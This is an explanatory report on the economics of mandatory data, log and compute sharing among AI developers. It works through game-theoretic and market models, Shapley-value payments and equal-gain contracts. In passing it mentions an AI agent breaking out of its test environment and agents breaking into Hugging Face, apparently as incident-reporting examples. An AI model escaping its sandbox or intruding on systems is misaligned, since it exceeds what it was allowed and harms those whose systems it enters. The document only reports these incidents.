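# Mandatory sharing of model access, logs and compute data among AI developers: effects on total welfare and on each developer

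## What is shared, who receives it, and what counts as a gain

A sharing mandate legally requires a company to give specified information or access to its rivals, a regulator or the public. Governments have begun to impose such mandates on developers of artificial intelligence for two reasons. The first is competition, since a company with far more data than anyone else may stay ahead because of it. The second is safety, since developers could learn from one another's accidents, and regulators need information to supervise them. In both cases, the company that complies bears a burden, and much of the benefit goes to others.

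From January 2027, Google must give anonymised search data to competing search engines under the Digital Markets Act, the European Union's competition law for very large platforms. The European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026) counts AI chatbots with a search function among these competitors. (Google has asked an EU court to annul the decision, as Macfarlanes' *The Price Of Being A Gatekeeper* (2026) reported.) A small rival can use these data to improve its results, and some of Google's users may then leave. People who search may get better answers from both companies. The total gains can therefore outweigh the losses even if Google ends up worse off.

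### Sorting the mandates

A developer can share model access, logs and compute data. *Model access* is the ability to query, test or inspect a model. It ranges from a login for an outside tester to publication of the weights, the trained numbers that make up the model. *Logs* are records of what a model or its users did, such as Google's search data or the record of an AI agent that broke out of its test environment. *Compute data* are figures on a developer's chips, computing capacity and training runs. Some laws already use such figures to decide which developers they cover. New York's RAISE Act, an AI safety law that takes effect in January 2027, covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). A company that registers under the act therefore tells the state something about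 the size of its largest training run.

Who receives the information matters as much as what is shared. Giving a rival the log of a serious accident may prevent a second accident, but it may also show the rival how the first developer built its system. A regulator that keeps the log confidential does not compete with developers for customers, but other developers learn nothing unless the regulator passes the lesson on. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, from the AI governance research institute GovAI, argues that this step is unreliable. OpenAI notified the EU authorities after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for AI models. Yet GovAI notes that the public has learned of recent incidents only from independent researchers and from disclosures by AI firms, breached companies and government evaluators.

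Publication gives the widest access, because the public includes every rival and would-be attacker, and the developer cannot charge any of them. *Modeling the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (2025) expresses the lost revenue in a formula. A developer picks an openness level between 0 (no release) and 1 (everything public, with no restrictions on use). The higher the level, the larger the share of revenue it forfeits, since it can no longer charge directly for use of the model, but it gains indirect benefits such as a better reputation. Sharing with named recipients leaves more room for conditions. For instance, the companies that receive Google's data may not train general-purpose AI models on it, according to the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*.

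Real proposals often combine several recipients. *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (Piper Alderman, 2026) summarises a plan that Australia's government announced on 10 November 2026. Under the plan, independent evaluators would get to examine models, the government would get rapid notice of incidents, and the public would get the companies' safety frameworks. Each duty has its own winners and losers, so the value of such a mandate has to be assessed one duty at a time.

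### Copies and machine hours

A developer that hands over a log still has the log. Colin-Mourre, Garrido-Lucero and Loiseau (2026), in *Pareto-Optimal and Strategyproof Data-Sharing Between Competitors*, build their model of rival firms on this fact. Firm $i$ starts with $n_i$ records and ends with

$$N_i = n_i + \sum_{j \neq i} Q_{j,i}\, n_j,$$

where $Q_{j,i}$ is the fraction of firm $j$'s records that firm $i$ receives. The formula has no term for what firm $i$ gives away. Two firms with 100 and 40 records that share everything end with 140 each. The firm that brought the 100 can still lose by this, but only by way of the market, when the other firm's product improves and customers move.

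Computing time differs from data because a developer loses any hour that a rival spends running jobs on its chips. *A Game-Theoretic Framework for Resource Allocation under Institutional Asymmetry* (Castaño-Yepes, Herrera and Parra-Domínguez, 2026) models a further loss. When two players pick the same resource, worth $p$, competition destroys a fraction $\lambda$ of its value and leaves $(1-\lambda)p$ for the two to divide. In one example, $p = 5$ and $\lambda = 0.7$, so the two users get 1.5 between them. A dataset worth 5 to each of two firms could yield as much as 10, less whatever competition between them destroys. An argument for compulsory data sharing therefore has very little bearing on compulsory sharing of chips.

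Compute data, like logs, are easy to copy, even though the chips they describe are not. A developer that shares model access by providing a copy of the weights keeps the original, but if it runs queries for others on its own servers, each query uses machine time.

Researchers who study shared computer clusters have a name for the least that a pool must offer its members. A pool satisfies *sharing incentives* if every member does at least as well inside it as it would alone with its own machines. Zahedi and Freeman (2026), in *Credit Fairness*, write this as

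$$U_{i,t}(a_i) \ge U_{i,t}(e_i),$$

where $a_i$ is what member $i$ receives from the pool, $e_i$ is what it owns, and $U_{i,t}$ is the value it has had from its machines up to round $t$. The inequality has to hold for every member after every round. *Incentives in Dominant Resource Fair Allocation under Dynamic Demands* (2021) compares against a fair share of the pool instead, $1/n$ for each of $n$ equal users or $w_i/\sum_j w_j$ for users with weights $w_i$, and also defines a weaker version that promises each user only some fraction $\alpha$ of that value. If members bring different things, one weight per member will not do. *Dominant Resource Fairness with Meta-Types* (2020) sets a separate weight for each type of resource, so that a member who contributes a great deal of disk space gets no priority on the graphics chips.

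The sharing incentives condition is weaker than it sounds. In an example of Zahedi and Freeman's, three members each own one unit of computing per round, for three rounds. The first two want 2 units every round. The third wants nothing in rounds one and two, and 6 units in round three. Alone, they would use 3, 3 and 1 units. A pool that splits each round's units evenly among the members who want them gives 4, 4 and 1. Total use rises from 7 to 9 and sharing incentives hold, but the third member has lent two units and got nothing for them. If the pool instead records loans and lets lenders reclaim them, which is the kind of rule Zahedi and Freeman favour, the third member takes all three units in the last round. Everyone then finishes with 3 units, and the total is still 9.

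All of the gain in this example comes from using chips that would otherwise sit idle. If in every round competing AI developers all want more chips than they have, none has any to lend, and a mandatory pool only moves chip hours from one developer to another.

### Payoffs, totals and the option to stay out

A *developer's payoff* is what one developer gains or loses, measured in profit or by how it values the outcomes. *Total welfare* is the sum of all developers' payoffs plus the gains and harms to users and third parties. Many models leave out users and third parties. Colin-Mourre and colleagues, for example, use "social welfare" to mean only the sum of the firms' profits, which is better called *total profit*. The distinction matters for AI because the harm that a safety law aims to prevent falls mostly on people who own no part of any developer.

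A *Pareto improvement* is a change that makes at least one party better off and none worse off. This is a much harder test to meet than a rise in total welfare, because the total rises even if one company gains 100 and another loses 99.

The *participation constraint* is the condition that a developer does at least as well inside a sharing scheme as outside it. Sharing incentives are the same constraint applied to a pool of machines. A voluntary scheme that violates the constraint fails because developers who lose from it leave. A mandate can keep those developers in the scheme, which is largely its purpose. But they still have reason to resist, and can go to court, withdraw a product from the country, collect less data the next year, or hand over the worst data the law allows.

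### Two small games

Suppose two developers of equal size each hold a log that the other could use. A developer that shares its log loses 1, in staff time and competitive advantage, and the other gains 3. If both share, each gets 3 − 1 = 2. If neither does, each gets 0. If only one shares, it gets −1 and the other gets 3.

If one developer shares, the other gets 2 by sharing and 3 by withholding. If one withholds, the other gets −1 by sharing and 0 by withholding. Withholding is better by 1 in both cases, so both withhold and each gets 0. This outcome is a *Nash equilibrium*, a combination of choices in which no player can do better by changing only its own choice. Both developers would prefer the outcome with 2 each, but neither can bring it about alone. A mandate moves both from 0 to 2, which is a Pareto improvement. It also satisfies the participation constraint if "outside" means a world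 in which nobody shares.

The game supports a mandate only where something stops the two developers from agreeing to share by contract, since otherwise they would do so without being compelled. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) says that American developers face one such obstacle, the fear that competition authorities will treat cooperation between rivals as an illegal restraint of trade. OpenAI and Anthropic evaluated each other's models in 2025, but only models already on the market, and Felstead suspects that this fear may have been the reason. He proposes legal protection for developers that want to cooperate. If fear of prosecution is the only obstacle, that protection would achieve as much as a mandate and be less intrusive.

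In the second game, one developer (the leader) has more data or capability than the other (the laggard). When the leader contributes, it loses 3 and the laggard gains 5. When the laggard contributes, it loses 1 and the leader gains 1.

| Who shares | Leader's payoff | Laggard's payoff | Total profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Laggard only | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Leader only | −3 | +5 | +2 |
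| Both | −2 | +4 | +2 |

Without a mandate, neither developer shares, for the same reason as before. A mandate on both raises total profit from 0 to 2 but leaves the leader 2 worse off, so it is not a Pareto improvement and the leader will oppose it. If the laggard pays the leader an amount $t$, the leader ends with $t - 2$ and the laggard with $4 - t$, so any payment between 2 and 4 leaves both better off than without sharing. At $t = 3$, each gains 1. Whoever sets the payment needs to know roughly how much the leader loses by sharing, and the leader has an incentive to exaggerate that loss.

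A voluntary sale could achieve as much as a mandate, since the laggard would pay up to 5 for the leader's contribution and the leader would accept anything above 3. When a real leader refuses every price a laggard can afford, sharing may cost the leader more than it brings the laggard, in which case a mandate would lower total profit. Alternatively, the laggard may be short of cash or unable to judge the data before buying them, or most of the benefit may go to users, whose gains the laggard's offer doesn't reflect. The case for compulsion in the second game depends on which of these explanations is true.

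A duty on the leader alone and a duty on both have the same total in the last two rows of the table, but the leader loses 3 under the first and 2 under the second. Castaño-Yepes and colleagues find the same pattern in a larger game with two players and five resources, which has six Nash equilibria. Two of them have a total of 18, split 12 and 6 in one and 6 and 12 in the other. The other four have a total of 17.7, even though no player can gain by moving alone. A stable outcome therefore need not have the highest total, and a developer cannot infer its own share from the total.

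The table counts only developers. If the leader shares model weights, and a criminal who obtains a copy from the laggard does harm worth 3, total profit still rises by 2 but total welfare falls by 1. The result also depends on who receives the files. Suppose 2 of the leader's cost of 3 comes from losing customers and 1 from preparing the files. If the files go to a regulator that keeps them confidential, the leader loses 1 and the laggard gains nothing, so total profit falls by 1. Nearly every duty to report to a regulator will look like a mistake in a model that leaves out users and third parties.

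Both games also assume that a developer under a mandate shares genuine information. Suppose each developer in the first game could comply by sending a useless file, which lowers its own payoff by 0.5 and gives the other nothing. Each would prefer this to sending the real file, because it leaves the sender 0.5 better off whatever the other does. Both would end at −0.5, which is worse than no sharing. *Compliance Moral Hazard and the Backfiring Mandate* (Ni, Zheng and Birge, 2026) studies a similar problem among banks that look for money launderers. In its simulations, banks reach 54% of the best attainable welfare when they share nothing, 56% when sharing is compulsory but lacks suitable rewards, and 87% when they are rewarded for the accuracy of their reports. A later investigation can prove the simulated banks' reports right or wrong, but no such check exists yet for many AI incidents.

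## Pooled data: why the total rises while the leader loses

The leader-and-laggard game in the last section assumed that sharing lowers the leader's payoff by 3 and raises the laggard's by 5. Colin-Mourre and colleagues derive such figures from customer behaviour. In their model, rival firms train predictive models on their records, better predictions attract customers, and price plays no part. The model fits search engines fairly closely, since they charge users nothing, but it fits a developer that sells subscriptions less well.

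### When firms compete on quality

A customer first chooses a firm and then accepts or rejects what it offers. The *precision* $P(N_i)$ is the probability that a visitor to firm $i$ accepts, and it rises with the number of records $N_i$ that the firm holds. The firm's share of all customers is

$$m_i = \frac{P(N_i)^r}{\sum_j P(N_j)^r + P_\varnothing}.$$

The exponent $r$ measures how strongly customers react to differences in precision, and $P_\varnothing$ represents how strongly firms outside the sharing scheme attract customers. A firm's profit is its market share times its precision, $u_i = m_i P(N_i)$. This product is the probability that a new customer buys from firm $i$.

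Suppose a firm with $n$ records has precision $P(n) = n/(n+10)$, so each extra record raises precision less than the one before. The leader has 90 records and the laggard 10, there are no other firms, and $r = 1$. The leader's precision is then 0.9 and the laggard's 0.5. Out of 1,000 customers, 643 visit the leader and 579 of them buy, while 357 visit the laggard and 179 of them buy. The profits are therefore 0.579 and 0.179, and their sum, calculated before rounding, is 0.757.

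Now suppose a mandate makes both firms share all their data with each other. Each then has 100 records and a precision of 100/110, or 0.909. Customers split evenly, so each firm earns 0.4545. The total is 0.909, 20% higher than before. The leader earns 0.124 less than it did before the mandate, and the laggard earns 0.276 more.

Nearly all of the increase comes from the people who used to visit the laggard. They accepted half of its offers and now accept 91%, which adds 146 sales per 1,000 customers. The leader's visitors add only 6, because 10 extra records help a firm little when it already has 90. But 143 customers switch from the leader to the laggard, taking about 130 sales with them, so the leader ends up with 124 fewer sales than before.

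Colin-Mourre and colleagues prove that full sharing gives a higher total profit than any other arrangement, whatever the number of firms and the sizes of their datasets. If there are no outside firms, total profit is an average of the firms' precisions, weighted by market share. This average cannot exceed the precision of a firm that holds every record, and full sharing gives every firm that precision. If there are outside firms, full sharing also makes the members as attractive as they can be, so they draw customers away from the outsiders.

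Part of the gain can thus come at the expense of companies not counted in the total. If the example also includes a third firm, with 90 records and outside the scheme, pooling by the other two cuts the leader's profit from 0.352 to 0.304 and the outsider's from 0.352 to 0.298. The leader loses 14% of its profit, compared with 21% without the third firm, because the laggard takes some of its new customers from the outsider. The three firms' combined profit still rises, from 0.813 to 0.906. But a mandate that covers only some AI developers could hurt an uncovered one more than the leader it was aimed at.

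Full sharing is also *Pareto-optimal*, which means that no other arrangement makes one firm better off without making another worse off. In the example, any change that helped the leader would hurt the laggard. Full sharing is not a Pareto improvement, however, because it leaves the leader worse off than at the start.

Some arrangements do leave every firm better off than no sharing, as Colin-Mourre and colleagues also prove, but in the 90/10 case they are extremely lopsided. If the leader receives all 10 of the laggard's records, it gains only if it gives back less than about 0.8 of a record out of its own 90. (The units could be millions of records.) The equal-gain contract, which the next section explains, falls within this range. The leader would agree to share a token amount but would refuse anything close to full sharing, so a mandate for that would have to override its refusal.

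### How far ahead is too far

The leader's loss depends on the size of its lead. In the table, the two firms always hold 100 records in total, and only the split between them changes.

| Records before sharing | Profits before sharing | Change for the leader | Change for the laggard | Rise in total profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 and 10 | 0.579 and 0.179 | −0.124 | +0.276 | 20% |
| 80 and 20 | 0.508 and 0.286 | −0.053 | +0.169 | 15% |
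| 70 and 30 | 0.471 and 0.346 | −0.017 | +0.108 | 11% |
| 60 and 40 | 0.443 and 0.386 | +0.011 | +0.068 | 10% |
| 50 and 50 | 0.417 and 0.417 | +0.038 | +0.038 | 9% |

The leader breaks even when it holds about 64 records and its rival holds 36. If the firms are closer than that, both gain from full sharing and could agree to it without a mandate. If they are further apart, the leader refuses. The total rises most in the cases where the leader loses most, so a policy that relies on consent achieves only the smaller gains.

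The break-even point depends on the other assumptions. If customers react more sharply to quality ($r = 2$), the leader loses slightly even at 60 to 40. A harder task increases both the gain from sharing when the leader is slightly ahead and the loss when it is far ahead. Suppose the 10 in the precision formula becomes 100, so that a firm needs ten times as many records to reach the same precision. At 60 to 40, the leader then gains 17% from full sharing, compared with 2.5% before, because extra data are still worth a lot to it. The break-even point moves out to about 67 to 33. At 90 to 10, the leader loses 37% of its profit, compared with 21% before.

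Colin-Mourre and colleagues studied task difficulty using real bookings from the travel site Expedia. They trained models to predict which type of hotel a customer would book, and counted a prediction as correct if the right type was among the model's top one, three or five guesses. Gains from sharing were largest when the model had only one guess, and when the firms' datasets were similar in size. However, they calculated those gains under the equal-gain contract, so the test doesn't show whether a leader would gain from full compulsory sharing.

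### When firms choose prices or quantities

Tsoy and Konstantinov (2023), in *Strategic Data Sharing between Competitors*, use data in a different way. Their firms use data to cut costs, as a taxi company does when it learns to schedule drivers better. A firm with $n$ records has a cost per unit of

$$c(n) = a + \frac{b}{n^\beta}.$$

Here $a$ is the cost with a perfect model, $b$ scales the avoidable cost above $a$, and $\beta$ (between 0 and 1) reflects the difficulty of the task, with lower values for harder tasks. Doubling the data halves the avoidable cost when $\beta = 1$ but removes only 29% of it when $\beta = 0.5$. Tsoy and Konstantinov point out that data that improve the product, rather than cut costs, lead to the same equations.

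A second parameter, $\gamma$, measures how similar the products are. At 0 they do not compete at all, and near 1 they are almost interchangeable. The firms then either choose how much to produce (*Cournot competition*) or choose their prices (*Bertrand competition*, which is usually fiercer). In the Cournot case with two firms, firm $i$ gains from full sharing if

$$(2-\gamma)\left(\frac{1}{n_i^{\beta}} - \frac{1}{(n_1+n_2)^{\beta}}\right) > \gamma\left(\frac{1}{n_{-i}^{\beta}} - \frac{1}{n_i^{\beta}}\right),$$

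where $n_{-i}$ is the number of records its rival has. The left side is the firm's own cost saving. The right side is the cost advantage that it gives up. For a laggard the right side is negative, so it always gains. For a leader both sides are positive, and the answer depends on the numbers.

When $\beta = 1$, the condition simplifies to $n_{-i}/n_i > \sqrt{\gamma/2}$. If $\gamma = 0.5$, the leader agrees to share only if its rival has more than half as much data as it does, or more than a third of the combined data. This threshold rises to about 41% of the combined data when the products are nearly identical ($\gamma$ close to 1) and falls to 18% when $\gamma = 0.1$. A leader with 90% of the combined data gains only if $\gamma$ is below 0.025, which means the two firms barely compete. If the products complement each other ($\gamma$ below 0), both firms always gain.

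Fiercer competition and easier tasks both raise the threshold. At $\gamma = 0.5$ and $\beta = 1$, the threshold is 33% of the combined data under Cournot competition and 35% under Bertrand. A harder task ($\beta = 0.5$) lowers the Cournot figure to 31%. Tsoy and Konstantinov name harder tasks and less similar products as the two things that encourage sharing, but product similarity matters far more in these examples.

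When the firms in this model can bargain over partial sharing, the smaller firm always hands over everything. The larger firm hands over a fraction that shrinks very quickly as its lead grows, roughly in proportion to $(n_2/n_1)^{\beta+2}$, where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the sizes of the larger and smaller datasets. With 90 and 10 records, $\gamma = 0.5$ and $\beta = 1$, the formula gives about 0.3% of the leader's data, or a quarter of one record. The precision model is mathematically very different, but in it too a firm with a large lead will share less than 1% of its data.

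Tsoy and Konstantinov consider a treaty among more than two firms that any firm can join, and whose members share data only with each other. They show that if a given firm joins, every firm with less data joins too, so any firms that stay out are the ones with the most data. If the treaty instead needs everyone's agreement, whether it takes effect depends on the largest firm. This is probably the best argument in these models for mandatory sharing, since no voluntary treaty can obtain the data that would help the other firms most.

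Mandatory sharing can raise total welfare here even though the leader objects. This model includes customers explicitly, and Tsoy and Konstantinov prove that full sharing between two Cournot firms raises the sum of profits and customers' gains if the firms' costs differ by no more than $\gamma/6$, on a scale where 1 is the most that any customer would pay. For instance, with $a = 0.3$, $b = 0.5$, $\beta = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.5$, and with 90 records for the leader and 10 for the laggard, sharing lowers the leader's profit by 4%, raises the laggard's by 20% and raises customers' gains by 7%. The leader's loss is much smaller than the 21% in the precision model, partly because the products are only moderately similar and partly because data affect only a small part of the cost.

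Sharing does not always raise total profit. In a variant of the model, customers spend a fixed share of their income on two interchangeable products, regardless of quality or price, and the leader never gains from sharing. Suppose the leader's unit cost is 1, the laggard's is 2, and sharing brings both to 1. The leader's profit falls from 44.4% of customers' spending to 25%, while the laggard's rises from 11.1% to 25%. Their combined profit falls from 55.6% to 50%, and the price drops from 3 to 2. In the precision model, better predictions create new sales, so the firms divide a larger total. When spending is fixed, there is no extra revenue to divide, and customers get the benefit. How far this result applies to AI developers depends on whether better models bring in new spending or mostly move existing customers from one developer to another.

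### When data reveal what a customer will pay

*Pareto-Improving Data-Sharing* (Gradwohl and Tennenholtz, 2022) models firms that use data to set prices, not to improve their products. A firm learns from the data how much each customer likes its product compared with the rival's, and so how much it can charge that customer. An AI developer that negotiates prices with business clients one by one could use logs in this way.

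Customers are spread evenly along a line of length 1, with one firm at each end. A customer's position represents their taste. Everyone values the product itself at $v$, so a customer who buys from a firm gains $v$ minus the price and minus $t$ times the distance to that firm. A firm can make a personal offer to any customer whose position it knows, but it must charge all other customers the same price.

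Suppose the leader knows every customer's position and the laggard knows none. Let $t = 16$, which gives round numbers. The table shows what happens if the leader reveals the positions of different groups of customers. Positions are measured from the laggard's end.

| Customers the leader reveals | Laggard's profit | Leader's profit | Total profit | Customers' welfare | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
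| None | 2 | 9 | 11 | $v - 16$ | $v - 5$ |
| All | 4 | 4 | 8 | $v - 12$ | $v - 4$ |
| From 1/4 to 1/2 | 3 | 8 | 11 | $v - 15$ | $v - 4$ |
| From 1/4 to 3/8 | 2.75 | 8.75 | 11.5 | $v - 15.75$ | $v - 4.25$ |
| From just above 0 to 1/2 | almost 4 | almost 12 | almost 16 | almost $v - 20$ | almost $v - 4$ |

If the leader reveals everything, both firms bid for every customer and prices fall. The leader loses 5, the laggard gains 2 and customers gain 4. Total welfare rises by 1 because every customer now buys from the nearer firm. No voluntary sale would take place, because the laggard would not pay the 5 that the leader would want as compensation. The two firms together lose 3, so the mandate appears to destroy value if customers' gains are left out.

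Revealing only some customers' positions can benefit customers and raise the firms' total profit. A customer at 0.3 is closer to the laggard, but the laggard charges a single price of 8, so the leader can win this customer with a personal offer of 1.60. If the leader reveals the customer's position, the laggard offers 6.40 and makes the sale. The customer pays more but gets a better match, for a net gain of 1.60. The laggard gains more than the leader loses. Among arrangements that harm no customer, revealing customers between 1/4 and 3/8 gives the highest total profit. The leader still loses 0.25 and needs a side payment to make up for it. If each firm instead holds data on half of the customers and they exchange matching groups, both gain without a side payment.

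The last row of the table shows how a voluntary deal can hurt customers. The leader shares data on nearly everyone on the laggard's side of the line, and both firms earn more than before. The laggard can now make personal offers to these customers, so only the few who are left pay its standard price, which it raises to almost 16. That price is the only alternative for customers on the leader's side, so the leader can charge them more too. Customers lose 4. Both firms would still sign the contract, and a regulator that approved data sharing whenever the firms were willing would allow it.

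Equal firms can also lose from full sharing in this model. Gradwohl and Tennenholtz divide customers into four equal groups: those known only to the first firm, only to the second, to both, and to neither. Full sharing cuts each firm's profit from 5.56 to 5 and raises customers' welfare from $v - 16$ to $v - 14$. A selective exchange raises each firm's profit to 5.78 and harms no customer. In the precision model, by contrast, two equal firms always gain from full sharing. The results differ because the data are used differently. Records that improve a product give firms more to sell, whereas records that reveal customers' tastes mostly make it easier to undercut a rival. The same log may serve both uses, and a mandate could limit the second by requiring the removal of anything that identifies a particular client.

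### When the recipient can get the data elsewhere

In all the models so far, a laggard that gets nothing from the leader has only its own data. *Data Sharing with a Generative AI Competitor* (Taitler, Madmon and colleagues, 2025) drops this assumption. A content firm, such as a publisher, chooses a fraction $\alpha$ of its material to share with an AI platform that competes for the same users. The platform then chooses an amount $x$ to buy from outside experts at $c$ per unit. The content firm keeps a user only if the platform has obtained the relevant item from neither source, so the firm's share of users is $(1-\alpha)(1-x)$.

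In Taitler and colleagues' main example, all users together are worth 1 to either company, and expert material costs 0.32 per unit. If the content firm shares nothing, the platform buys everything from experts and takes all the users. The content firm earns 0 and the platform 0.68. If the content firm shares 68% of its material, the platform attracts 68% of users with it. Buying more from experts would gain the platform no more than it spent, so it stops buying, and the content firm keeps 32% of the users. The example also assumes that the content firm pays the platform 0.1 per unit to take the material. The content firm then earns 0.252 and the platform 0.748, so both do better than without sharing.

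Here it makes sense for the content firm to pay the platform, its competitor, to take its data, because the data keep the platform from buying something worse for the content firm. Such a payment looks absurd in the 90/10 example. In the basic version of the model, both companies gain only if the price of the data is zero or negative. If the experts' material overlaps less with the content firm's, both can also gain at a positive price.

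A mandate to share everything would undo this strategy. At a price of zero, the content firm would voluntarily share 68% of its material and earn 0.32, and the platform would earn 0.68. If the law required the firm to share the remaining 32%, the firm would earn 0 and the platform 1. The total stays at 1, so the mandate only moves money from the content firm to the platform. These totals leave out the experts, who lose work when the two companies share voluntarily, and the users, whose platform then has only 68% of the material.

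An outside supplier changes the 90/10 example just as much. Suppose the laggard can buy 90 equivalent records elsewhere, and would do so if the leader refused to share. If the leader refuses, its precision is 0.9 against the laggard's 0.909, and its profit is 0.448. Full sharing raises its profit to 0.4545, so it would rather share, even without payment from the laggard. A leader that fights hard against a mandate therefore presumably believes that rivals cannot get similar data at a reasonable price.

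### What the models leave out

Records are interchangeable in the precision model and in the main version of Tsoy and Konstantinov's model, but AI developers' logs are not. A small developer may have seen a failure that the leader has never seen, and its 10 records could then be worth more than the leader's last 50. Even so, the leader in the 90/10 example would lose by pooling. It starts with 0.579, and if both firms end up with equal precision and there are no outsiders, neither can earn more than 0.5, however good the pooled data are. Tsoy and Konstantinov also try a version in which the two firms' data describe somewhat different conditions. Pooling then saves both firms less, but the condition for the leader to gain stays the same.

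The precision model also assumes that two firms with the same data have equally good products. If the leader is ahead because of its chips, staff or methods, it may keep much of its lead after sharing. Tsoy and Konstantinov allow for such differences in an extension and find that a firm is more willing to share if its own model is poor or its rival's is already good. A leader facing a weak rival that badly needs data is the least willing.

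These analyses mostly leave out privacy, and none of their welfare totals includes a loss to people whose records are shared without their consent. Tsoy and Konstantinov note that a firm could share only the records of people who consent, which limits the fraction it can share. Gradwohl and Tennenholtz argue that privacy rules can block exchanges that would benefit everyone, but accept that regulators must weigh this against what the rules protect.

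These models also leave out safety. As in the small games of the last section, the totals omit any harm to third parties that a shared log prevents or a second highly capable model adds. The models also treat existing data as fixed, so they cannot show a developer collecting less data once it knows that rivals will receive it.

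## Paying the contributor: equal-gain rules and the Google search data decision

When the firms with 90 and 10 records pool everything, the leader loses 0.124 and the laggard gains 0.276. The laggard could compensate the leader for twice its loss and still gain. The simplest compensation is a cash payment. The two could also divide the pooled data unequally, so that the leader keeps its advantage, or an administrator could work out how much each firm's data add to the pool and reward it accordingly.

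### How much should the laggard pay?

Any payment from the laggard to the leader between 0.124 and 0.276 leaves both firms better off than without sharing. At 0.2, the leader ends with 0.655 and the laggard with 0.255, so each gains 0.076. At 0.240, both profits rise by 20%. But 0.240 is more than the laggard's profit of 0.179 before sharing, so a small developer might be unable to pay it in advance. It could pay a share of its later revenue instead, though the leader would then have to trust a rival's accounts.

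The range does not say where within it the payment should fall. The best-known rule for settling this is the *Shapley value*, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953. Imagine that the firms join the pool one at a time, and credit each with the amount by which its arrival raises the pool's value. That amount depends on the order of arrival, so the rule takes the average over all possible orders. For firm $i$ in a set $F$ of $m$ firms, this gives

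$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(m-|S|-1)!}{m!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr],$$

where $v(S)$ is the value that the group $S$ can produce by itself. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of $S$ arrive before firm $i$.

In the 90/10 example, the leader alone is worth 0.579, the laggard alone 0.179, and the two together 0.909. If the leader arrives first, its credit is 0.579 and the laggard's is the remaining 0.331. If the laggard arrives first, its credit is 0.179 and the leader's is 0.731. The averages are 0.655 for the leader and 0.255 for the laggard. Full sharing leaves each firm with 0.455, so the laggard owes the leader 0.2. This is halfway between 0.124 and 0.276 because, with two firms, the Shapley value splits the gain from cooperation equally.

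With more firms, the rule also takes account of what the data contain. Suppose three developers pool their logs, and each distinct failure in the pool is worth 1. Developer A has seen failures 1 and 2, B has seen only failure 2, and C has seen only failure 3. A gets full credit for failure 1, and C gets full credit for failure 3. The credit for failure 2 goes to whichever of A and B joins first, and either order is equally likely, so each gets half. A ends with 1.5, B with 0.5 and C with 1. A rule that counted records would treat B and C alike, even though A's log already contains everything in B's.

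Anyone who runs such a scheme would have to watch for duplicates. If B enters a subsidiary that holds a copy of B's log, three members hold failure 2, and B and its subsidiary together collect two-thirds of the credit for it instead of half. The calculation also takes a lot of computing, since ten firms can form 1,023 groups, and finding their values might require training a separate model for each one. When the members compete, a group's value also depends on whether the firms outside it are pooling their data. This problem doesn't arise with two firms, because if they don't share, each works alone.

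### Paying in data

Colin-Mourre and colleagues propose a rule that requires no payments. They look for the division of the data that raises every firm's profit by the same percentage.

Let $D$ be the denominator of the market-share formula before sharing, and $D'$ the denominator afterwards. Since a firm's profit is its market share times its precision, it equals $P(n_i)^{r+1}/D$ before sharing and $P(N_i)^{r+1}/D'$ afterwards. The firm's profit therefore grows by the factor

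$$\left(\frac{P(N_i)}{P(n_i)}\right)^{r+1} \frac{D}{D'}.$$

The fraction $D/D'$ is the same for every firm, so gains are equal only if every firm's precision grows by the same factor $k$. In that case, the ratio between any two firms' market shares doesn't change, and no member wins customers from another.

A larger $k$ means a larger profit for everyone, so the firms want $k$ as high as possible. The leader sets the limit. No firm can hold more than the whole pool, $n_{\max}$, and the leader, which starts closest to that ceiling, reaches it first. This gives

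$$k = \frac{P(n_{\max})}{P(n_{\text{leader}})}, \qquad N_i = P^{-1}\bigl(k\,P(n_i)\bigr).$$

The second formula gives the number of records each firm ends with. The leader receives everything, while every other firm receives only enough to raise its precision by the same factor. If every firm is in the scheme, each firm's profit also grows by a factor of $k$.

With 90 and 10 records, $k$ is 0.9091/0.9, or 1.0101. The leader receives all 10 of the laggard's records. The laggard's precision may rise only from 0.5 to 0.505, which takes about a fifth of one of the leader's 90 records. Each firm's profit rises by 1%, to 0.584 for the leader and 0.180 for the laggard. Out of 1,000 customers, 8 more buy than before, compared with 152 more under full sharing.

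The contract performs better when the firms start closer together, as the table shows.

| Records before sharing | Records the laggard receives | Rise in each profit, equal-gain contract | Rise in total profit, full sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 and 10 | 0.2 | 1.0% | 20% |
| 80 and 20 | 1.4 | 2.3% | 15% |
| 70 and 30 | 5.3 | 3.9% | 11% |
| 60 and 40 | 16 | 6.1% | 10% |
| 50 and 50 | 50 | 9.1% | 9% |

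For equal firms, the contract is the same as full sharing. For very unequal firms, it limits every firm to the small improvement the leader can still make. A harder task leaves the leader more room to improve. For example, if the 10 in the precision formula becomes 100, the gain at a 90 to 10 split is 5.6%.

Colin-Mourre and colleagues prove that this contract is Pareto-optimal among arrangements in which firms trade only data for data. If money is allowed, full sharing with a payment of 0.2 raises the leader's profit by 13% and the laggard's by 43%, so both firms would prefer it to the contract. The contract is useful when such payments are impractical. Its formula for $N_i$ also does not include $r$ or the strength of outside firms, so rivals who disagree about how customers behave can still agree on how to divide the data.

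The contract would be of little use to a competition authority. It requires firms to share only to the extent that no firm's relative position changes, whereas authorities usually impose sharing so that rivals can challenge the leader. The contract suits an industry whose members want to improve their products together without changing their market shares.

### Would firms declare all their data?

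To apply any of these rules, an administrator must know how much data each firm holds. Colin-Mourre and colleagues assume that each firm sends a copy of its data to a trusted central body, which then hands out the shares. A firm cannot overstate how much data it has, because it must supply every record it claims, but it can withhold records and still use them itself.

A rule is *strategyproof* if each firm does best by declaring its true amount, whatever the others declare. The equal-gain contract is strategyproof if $P$ is *concave*, meaning that each extra record adds less precision than the one before.

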